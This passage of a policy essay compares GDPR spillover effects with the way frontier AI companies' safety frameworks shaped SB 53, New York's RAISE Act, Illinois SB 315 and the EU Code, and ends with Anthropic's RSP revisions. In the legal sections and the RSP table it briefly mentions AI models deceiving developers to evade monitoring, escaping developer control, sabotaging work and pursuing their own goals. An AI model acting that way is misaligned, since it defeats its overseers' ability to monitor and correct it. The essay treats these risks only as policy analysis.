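5. Non-divisibility. Something must stop the company from simply following the rule in Europe and a looser one elsewhere.

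When all five conditions hold, companies follow the European rule worldwide, and some then lobby other governments to adopt it. Vogel's California effect applies mainly to product standards, whereas most of the GDPR is a process standard, because it governs what a company does with data after collecting it. Bradford's theory can cover such a rule as long as the company finds it hard to run one process for Europe and another elsewhere.

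### When can a company split its practices?

Bradford gives three reasons why a company might be unable or unwilling to act differently in different jurisdictions. One is legal non-divisibility, where complying with one jurisdiction's decision determines what the company does everywhere. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Justice Department had cleared it. The two companies could not merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so they abandoned the deal.

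Technical non-divisibility means a company cannot separate its European activity from the rest. When someone in Paris exchanges messages with someone in São Paulo, the record contains information about both. If the company must delete the Parisian's data, it may be unable to do so without affecting the Brazilian's.

Economic non-divisibility means that the company could run two versions but would save money by running one. Most cases are of this kind, including the carmaker that drops its dirtier design once enough states require the clean one. In software, the cost of running two versions depends partly on how early they have to diverge. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for when developers must change a fundamental feature of a product near the start and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. A consent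 notice shown only to visitors from certain countries does not require early forking.

Companies can therefore apply some of a law's requirements worldwide and others only where the law is in force. Suppose a social network has 2 billion users, 400 million of them in Europe. European law requires it to let users download and delete their data. Offering the same tools to the other 1.6 billion users would cost 5 cents each a year, or $80 million, while maintaining separate systems would cost $100 million, so the company offers the tools to everyone. European law also requires it to ask permission before tracking people for advertising, which reduces its revenue by $2 a user each year. Asking everyone else would cost it $3.2 billion a year, so it pays for a second system and asks only Europeans.

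### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

The GDPR easily meets the conditions other than non-divisibility. No large internet company wants to leave the EU market, and the fines are high enough to worry even a company of that size. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maximum fine under earlier European privacy law ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. Under the GDPR it is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, that is €1.6 billion. The largest fine so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta, Facebook's owner.

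The EU also made it harder for companies to avoid its law by moving operations elsewhere. The previous law, from 1995, applied to a foreign company only if it used equipment in the EU. The GDPR applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, wherever it keeps its servers.

Two of the largest American technology companies differed on non-divisibility. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the rights at the heart of the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. These rights let customers see what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it and take it to another service. No law outside Europe required all of this, so it was de facto spread. It was also a private standard in the countries where Microsoft went beyond the law.

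In early 2018, Facebook's terms of service for all users outside the United States and Canada were with its Irish subsidiary. The GDPR covers a company established in the EU even when its users live elsewhere, so those terms could have brought users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America under European law. In April, Reuters reported that Facebook would move these users, about 1.5 billion people, to terms with its American parent company. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere.

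If Facebook kept that promise, a user in Brazil would see the same settings as a user in Belgium but could no longer rely on the Irish contract to bring a complaint under European law. Facebook could cheaply keep its software uniform while limiting its liability to users outside Europe, which could have been very expensive. LinkedIn, which Microsoft had bought in 2016, also moved its users outside Europe from Irish to American terms that spring. A company can thus voluntarily offer the substance of a foreign law without being bound by it, and remain free to withdraw the offer.

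### What changed on 110,000 websites

Companies' announcements are weak evidence of what they do with data. Peukert and colleagues instead tracked the behaviour of 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They used a public archive that loads each site's home page about every two weeks and records which outside servers it contacts. A typical page contacts about 15 outside domains, which supply advertising, traffic analysis, videos and other services. Some of these domains place cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same device later.

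The researchers sorted the sites by the owner's location and whether the site had a European audience. They then estimated how much the number of outside domains dropped when the GDPR took effect, allowing for each group's existing trend and for fixed differences between sites.

| Site owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that place cookies |
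|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU owner, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row, which contains about 62 percent of the sites, is the test of de facto spread. The law did not cover these sites, but they still cut back on outside domains, though only by 2.2 percent, or roughly one domain for every three sites. By November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had also returned to its earlier level before it fell again late in the year, along with everyone else's. The sites that the law did cover, however, kept their use of cookies down.

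Even this small effect may overstate how many owners chose to follow a law that did not bind them. Peukert and colleagues counted a site as having a European audience if it used a European country's web address, was written in an EU language other than English, or ranked in an EU country's traffic lists. An English-language site could fail all three tests and still have some European visitors. Its owner might have cut back because it was unclear whether the law applied, and the researchers say this uncertainty was considerable at the time. The study also has no group of sites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so Peukert and colleagues avoid strong causal claims. They checked whether the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained Facebook users' data, could explain the drop. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal broke in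 March 2018.

Less popular websites made most of the changes. Bradford's theory implies the opposite, since large multinational companies serve both markets and would save the most by running a single version. But these companies may also be the ones that can best afford separate versions.

The GDPR also slightly strengthened Google, the leading supplier of these services. After the law took effect, about 2.6 percent fewer sites used Google's services, but its competitors lost more, so its market share rose by 0.27 percentage points from just under 30 percent. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, although Google did not bring about the law.

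### How many countries have followed?

De jure spread looks much stronger. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, starting with Sweden in 1973 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first such law over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

The total measures the spread of privacy law, not of the GDPR. It includes EU members, and about 120 countries already had laws in early 2017, before the GDPR applied. Many of those laws borrowed from the EU's 1995 law, but others drew on international guidelines or neighbours' laws. Totals also depend on what the researcher counts. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey report a lower figure for around the same time in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*.

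A count also treats a law that nobody enforces the same as one with an independent regulator and large fines. It doesn't show whether the law binds the police and security services, or whether people can get compensation when a company misuses their data. The total doesn't change when a country revises its law, which matters more now. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) finds for the first time that revisions to existing laws are more important than first laws in countries that had none. Only 12 countries joined the list in 2023 and 2024.

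Companies probably had less to do with this spread than Bradford's theory suggests, because the EU gives governments a direct incentive to match its rules. If the European Commission issues an "adequacy decision", finding that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, companies can send data there from Europe without extra safeguards. This works rather like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, in that countries that meet the standard get easier access. Governments, like companies, can also keep separate standards for different markets. Japan obtained its decision in 2019 partly by adopting supplementary rules that apply only to data arriving from the EU, which gave Europeans' data some protections that its own citizens' data did not have.

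### Weaker laws with the industry's support

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so its states have written their own. In 2018 a California property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy law to a popular vote. Google, Facebook and the large telephone companies gave money to defeat it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the proposal if the legislature passed an acceptable law by the end of June, which it did within about a week. The companies disliked the new law but preferred it to one approved by voters, which would have been much harder for the legislature to amend.

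The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete the data companies hold about them and stop companies from selling it. Residents can sue over certain data breaches, but otherwise they rely on the state to enforce the law. In 2020 voters approved another of Mactaggart's proposals, which strengthened the Act and created a dedicated privacy regulator.

In other states, technology companies also supported legislation. Microsoft publicly backed a privacy bill in Washington, its home state, that borrowed some of the GDPR's vocabulary and several of its rights. The state Senate passed versions of it by large majorities in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each failed because the two chambers could not agree on enforcement. Consumer groups and their allies in the House wanted residents to be able to sue companies, while the Senate's bills left enforcement to the state attorney general.

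Virginia passed a law on the same model in March 2021. In November of that year, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill and had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Virginians gained the rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, much the same rights Microsoft had offered its customers in 2018. They cannot sue under the law, and the attorney general must give a company 30 days to fix a violation before taking it to court. Virginia counts a transfer of data as a sale only if it is made for money, whereas California also counts exchanges for other benefits.

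A company that would prefer no law may still have good reason to draft one. Suppose that strictness runs from 0 to 10 and each point costs the company 10 a year. If the company does nothing, it expects a 60 percent chance of a law at 7 and a 40 percent chance of no law, for an average cost of 42. A law at 3 would cost it only 30, so it offers the legislature a draft at that level. If the chance of the strict law were below about 43 percent, the company would do better to oppose any law. California's law made the threat of a strict law credible, and so probably helped to produce weaker laws elsewhere.

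These laws pose a problem for the idea of an upward pull. Virginia's law was an improvement on having no law, and it bound competitors to a standard that at least one leading company already followed. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft's policy inspired the text, though, and both drew on the GDPR. But compared with California's law, the model that the industry had supplied offered similar rights with less enforcement. Letting people access and delete their data costs little for a company that has already built the tools for Europe, whereas lawsuits would be a new expense that no company had volunteered to bear. The leaders' private standards were therefore consistent with their lobbying, because both left out the most expensive part of a strict law.

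Most states that legislated over the next few years followed Virginia's structure more closely than California's. *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know* counts 24 states with privacy laws, 20 of them with laws in effect by July 2026. The Clean Air Act lets other states adopt California's car emissions standards only if they copy them exactly, so companies could not offer those states a milder version. No similar rule stops states from passing weaker versions of California's privacy law.

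Washington, which had repeatedly rejected the compromise, passed a stricter law in 2023 that covers only health data and lets residents sue. It still had no general privacy law, while people in some other states had already gained general privacy rights, so it is hard to say whether holding out served Washington's residents better.

### Europe's plan to loosen the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The most contested change was to the definition of personal data. Information would not necessarily count as personal for a company that could not identify the person it described, even if someone else could. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Other changes would reduce the number of cookie notices and make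 it easier to train AI systems on personal data.

Large technology companies wanted the Commission to go further. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reports that CCIA Europe, a lobby group for companies such as Google and Amazon, called for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review". These companies had spent heavily on complying with the GDPR, but they did not defend it the way American refrigeration manufacturers, which had new equipment to sell, defended the limits on HFCs. Most spending on privacy compliance brings a technology company no such sales, and the restrictions on using data reduce its revenue every year.

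The member governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. They rejected the new definition of personal data but accepted some easing of the rules on AI training, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They would also let websites place cookies without consent for purposes such as measuring their audience. A month later, a coalition that includes the French human rights group LDH appealed to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

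Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position. In early December 2026 its talks were on hold because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. The GDPR's existing text therefore remains in force.

If the EU loosens the law, the countries that copied it will keep their own versions until they choose to change them. The adequacy test is less stable because it measures other countries' protection against current EU law. A weaker GDPR would lower the standard a country has to meet for easy data transfers, so countries would have less reason to pass a strict law.

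## How AI companies' safety frameworks were written into law

Frontier AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks before legislators wrote the laws, whereas companies adjusted to the GDPR after European legislators had written it. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

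According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first RSP to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Many of the companies that later wrote frameworks modelled them on this one.

Leading AI companies made their promises collective in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine frontier AI policies and bills by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 20 signatories. They agreed to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, and withhold models whose risks were unacceptable, but nobody could fine them for breaking these promises. CSIS thinks the light text probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

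### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with any necessary redactions, and follow it. The protocol itself would have had to be strong enough that a company following it would be taking reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

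Other duties applied regardless of what the company wrote. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to completely shut down the model and every copy under its control. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify their customers and be able to cut off their access.

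If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Critics had objected to the new liability, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In his veto message, Newsom instead argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He accepted that "safety protocols must be adopted" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but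 wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading.

The working group he convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. As Ziosi and colleagues explain it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government gets the means to check their claims.

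### What the laws require

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this approach. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act disagree partly because the act has had two versions. The first, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, defined the companies it covered by their spending on computing power. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that she and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace that version when she signed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened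 to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. The vote was 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance System* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the bill's annual audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

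The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details, so the EU had experts draw up a Code of Practice, completed in 2025, whose safety and security chapter explains how to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the Act's requirements either way.

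The table compares the vetoed bill, the Code's safety chapter and the three state laws. The New York column gives the amended text.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | EU Code (2025) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, and it must meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, possibly in summary | Yes, from January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
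| Risk assessment | Before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | Yes, including large-scale manipulation | By the company's own method, with a published summary | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | None required; companies disclose any they use | As in California | Annual audit from January 2028 |
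| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Brief, but a separate EU law applies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Required | Required if the company judges the risk unacceptable | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Set by the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
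| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; operators of large computing clusters; auditors | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the EU designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California, with audits by outside firms |

All three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Companies must report any such harm that occurs. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.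 In all three states, they must report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but it is 72 hours in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

New York's law can become stricter without a new vote. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Early drafts of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to revise the law's main definitions, but the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

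### The format became law, and the safeguards did not

In all three states, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds and which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one. But none of the laws sets a threshold or specifies which safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) was much more specific. A version that applied before 2026 linked its thresholds to a defined set of safeguards called the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once those safeguards were in place. Until then, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Legislators made the format of such a policy compulsory but let each company decide what to put in it.

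The state laws also do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model unless the company's own framework says it will. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS considers this decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to make it, and that another company might have decided differently.

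SB 53 penalizes only missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that follows a weak framework and describes it honestly has broken none of these rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reads SB 53 as creating a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but the enacted text does not go that far. The legislature's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law sets no penalty for failing to take it.

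### Why a company might promise less

A law that holds each company to its own framework can punish the company that promises the most. Suppose one developer's framework contains 20 specific safeguards and another's contains 5, and each safeguard independently has a 5 percent chance of lapsing during the year. The first developer has a 64 percent chance of at least one violation, and the second has a 23 percent chance. If one of the first developer's safeguards lapses, the attorney general can sue it, even though it still has 19 working and the second developer has at most 5. The first developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend fewer promises and vaguer wording.

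The fines alone are too small to have much effect. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt a company much more by damaging trust in it. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to follow a framework. The size of the fine does, however, depend on how serious the violation was.

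Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the statute's requirements and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. So when Anthropic dropped the RSP's commitment to pause in February 2026, it was changing a document that SB 53 did not require it to follow. SB 53 still places some limits on what Anthropic can say in the RSP, because it also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a company's statement that it aims to do something can be true even if the company then fails to do it.

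A company can also change the framework that binds it. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. It can therefore avoid a violation by removing a commitment before acting against it. Anthropic wrote that the law keeps companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", which is accurate because the law requires companies to disclose such changes but still allows them.

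SB 1047 would have given companies a reason to promise more in their safety protocols. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A leading company that improved its protocol would have strengthened its own position in court and increased the legal risk for competitors that did not follow. The laws that passed contain a much weaker version of this incentive, requiring a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" but not to match them.

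### How much did the frameworks shape the laws?

GovAI writes that company frameworks "served as a foundation" for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic says only that the principles behind voluntary standards such as the RSP helped inform early AI policy. Neither traces particular provisions to particular frameworks.

CSIS instead argues that companies, officials, academics and advocacy groups developed the frameworks and the laws together between autumn 2023 and 2025. Some people worked on several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and a co-author of the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group, now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who helped write Ziosi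 and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53, now works at the state office that receives incident reports under the law.

The capability threshold is the best evidence in the bills' wording that the companies influenced the law. SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, but its list of what a protocol must contain does not mention capability thresholds. SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the safeguards they will apply depending on the results of testing against them. The RSP and the frameworks modelled on it have the same if-then structure. However, several companies had such frameworks by 2025, so the text does not show that legislators took the idea from Anthropic in particular.

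Much of the rest came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 defined a safety protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and SB 53 uses the same words to define a framework. In SB 1047, the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York and Illinois use the same phrase. Illinois's audit provision also follows SB 1047 closely, including the requirement that auditors examine the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The New York and Illinois provisions on reporting and audits that go beyond SB 53 therefore trace back to SB 1047.

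The audit's wording comes from SB 1047, but company practice may be a second source. According to GovAI, Anthropic's RSP provides for a third party to review each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The statute does not mention this review, but if Illinois legislators had it in mind, the audit would be the clearest case of a leading firm's practice becoming law, because most companies had not volunteered for one.

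States also influenced each other, and later legislators could copy a statute without looking at any company's policy. The New York legislature approved its bill three months before California approved SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the two as similar. Hochul then moved New York's law closer to California's, and Illinois drew substantially on both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

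Anthropic's endorsement came too late to shape the text of SB 53. It announced the endorsement on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments and five days before the Senate's final vote. Anthropic had tried to influence the debate earlier by publishing its own proposal for a transparency law. CSIS ranks this proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine texts it compared. Anthropic later summarised the proposal's main points, which included published frameworks and whistleblower protection but not reporting incidents to the government. SB 53 requires such reports, so on that point it went further than Anthropic had publicly asked.

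GovAI's claim is weakest for the EU AI Act. European negotiators were working on the Act's rules for general-purpose models in autumn 2023, when the RSP was only weeks old and no other company had published a comparable framework. Company frameworks could have had more influence on the Code of Practice, which experts drafted after the Act passed. GovAI notes that the Code gives the Act's relevant provisions their detail.

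### Did stricter bills fail because companies weren't already complying?

CSIS also finds that the strictest proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The drafts mostly support this. No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included the shutdown requirement. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Earlier versions of New York's bill contained outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a ban on deploying high-risk models, none of which remained in the final version. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because once it passed, other legislators quickly moved their bills towards the same level of strictness.

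Illinois is the exception, having passed compulsory audits almost unanimously in 2026 after they had failed in California in 2024 and 2025 and in New York. A separate bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had already proposed audits of large developers. SB 53 therefore did not permanently set how strict state laws would be.

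The pattern does not show that the milder bills passed because they matched existing practice. Companies tend to fight hardest against duties they have not already taken on, so industry opposition would produce the same result. There are also very few cases, and in two of the largest states the outcome depended on each state's governor. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the strictest of these bills would have become the model for other states.

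The sequence also gives little evidence that voluntary standards prevented a stricter law in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks, and the Seoul commitments were in place, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, so these had not satisfied most legislators. In the known passages of his veto message, Newsom does not argue that the companies were already handling the problem. The frameworks probably mattered more afterwards, when they gave Newsom and the legislature a rule they could agree on and the leading companies could easily meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) reports that Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

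On balance, the drafts fit CSIS's account better than the claim that company frameworks were the foundation of these laws. Legislators were already writing a stricter law when most of the frameworks were new, and they reused much of its wording in these laws. The frameworks supplied the idea of capability thresholds and made a disclosure law easier to pass.

### Did the law rise or record existing practice?

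The central duty in SB 53 mostly wrote into law what the leading companies were already doing. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the law also gave these companies new duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the state and sending it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They also may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and take serious concerns to the authorities.

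The law required more of other companies than they were already doing. CSIS cites the Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic got a B– and every other leading developer got a C or worse. It also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 percent. These are the judgements of campaigning and research groups, and a low grade doesn't show that a company would have violated SB 53. But the grades suggest that companies varied in how well they followed the practices the law codified, as the California legislature also found.

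SB 53 required much less than Anthropic's RSP. In September 2025 the RSP still included specific safeguards and a commitment to pause, neither of which the law required. The law raised the minimum from nothing to a published, enforceable plan, but it let each company choose the level of safety in that plan.

The law may also have begun to influence company policy. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In February, Anthropic revised its RSP to introduce Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months and which cover some models that only its staff can use. GovAI finds the reports' content broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change, but the timing fits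 CSIS's view that companies and governments have been influencing each other.

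## Whether the leading AI company keeps its standard while it waits for law

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic's RSP still included a promise to pause if the company could not make its next models safe enough. Eight weeks later, Anthropic dropped that promise, which was the strictest part of its standard. American states had begun to require frameworks by then, but none required the safeguards or the pause.

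### What Anthropic hoped the RSP would do

Anthropic had expected the policy to make its staff build certain safeguards faster, because they could not launch a model without them. It also expected rivals to copy the policy, and thought the copies might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model reached a dangerous capability, Anthropic would protect the model and use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need governments' help with the most demanding safeguards, such as those against misuse by foreign states.

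In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the first half of this plan had worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it had built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous material. It had switched on the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Rivals had adopted safety frameworks, and governments had begun to require them. Some rivals had also added similar classifiers to block material on biological weapons.

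The second half had not worked. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Federal politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and support for safety had grown little among them.

This was a serious problem for the RSP, because Anthropic could keep its later promises only if governments helped in time. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND considered the highest level of security in the report "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

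### What version 3.0 changed

Under the previous version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic had to use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until Anthropic met the security standard.

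Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model will not make a catastrophe much more likely |
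| Help expert teams make new weapons that could be far worse than past pandemics | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against most state attackers |
| Sabotage important work it has access to | Report on its abilities, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that it will not do so |
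| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour and get outside review | Make a strong argument covering outside attackers, malicious staff and the AI's own goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations in the first and third rows by itself, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for the other two rows. According to GovAI, the old RSP had presented some of the recommendations, including the higher level of security, as Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

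Three promises depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those in the table's last row. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, delaying its own model if necessary. The third promise applies more widely. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

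None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Yet Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it was the company's main reason for rewriting the policy.

The old pause commitment also had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception. If another company was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Strong safeguards were still the default, and Anthropic could weaken them only if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker commitments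 and strengthens them if rivals are careful, so it no longer has to invoke an exception in public before it goes ahead.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the policy had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

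Anthropic has twice loosened a requirement shortly before it might have applied. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It reasoned that the misuse ASL-3 guards against would involve many users getting around the classifiers, so a few employees able to steal the model made little difference. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required it to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had also published a report on 10 February on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and its Risk Reports still cover that risk, but version 3.0 does not require it to show that the risk is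 acceptably low.

### Was it right to drop the pause?

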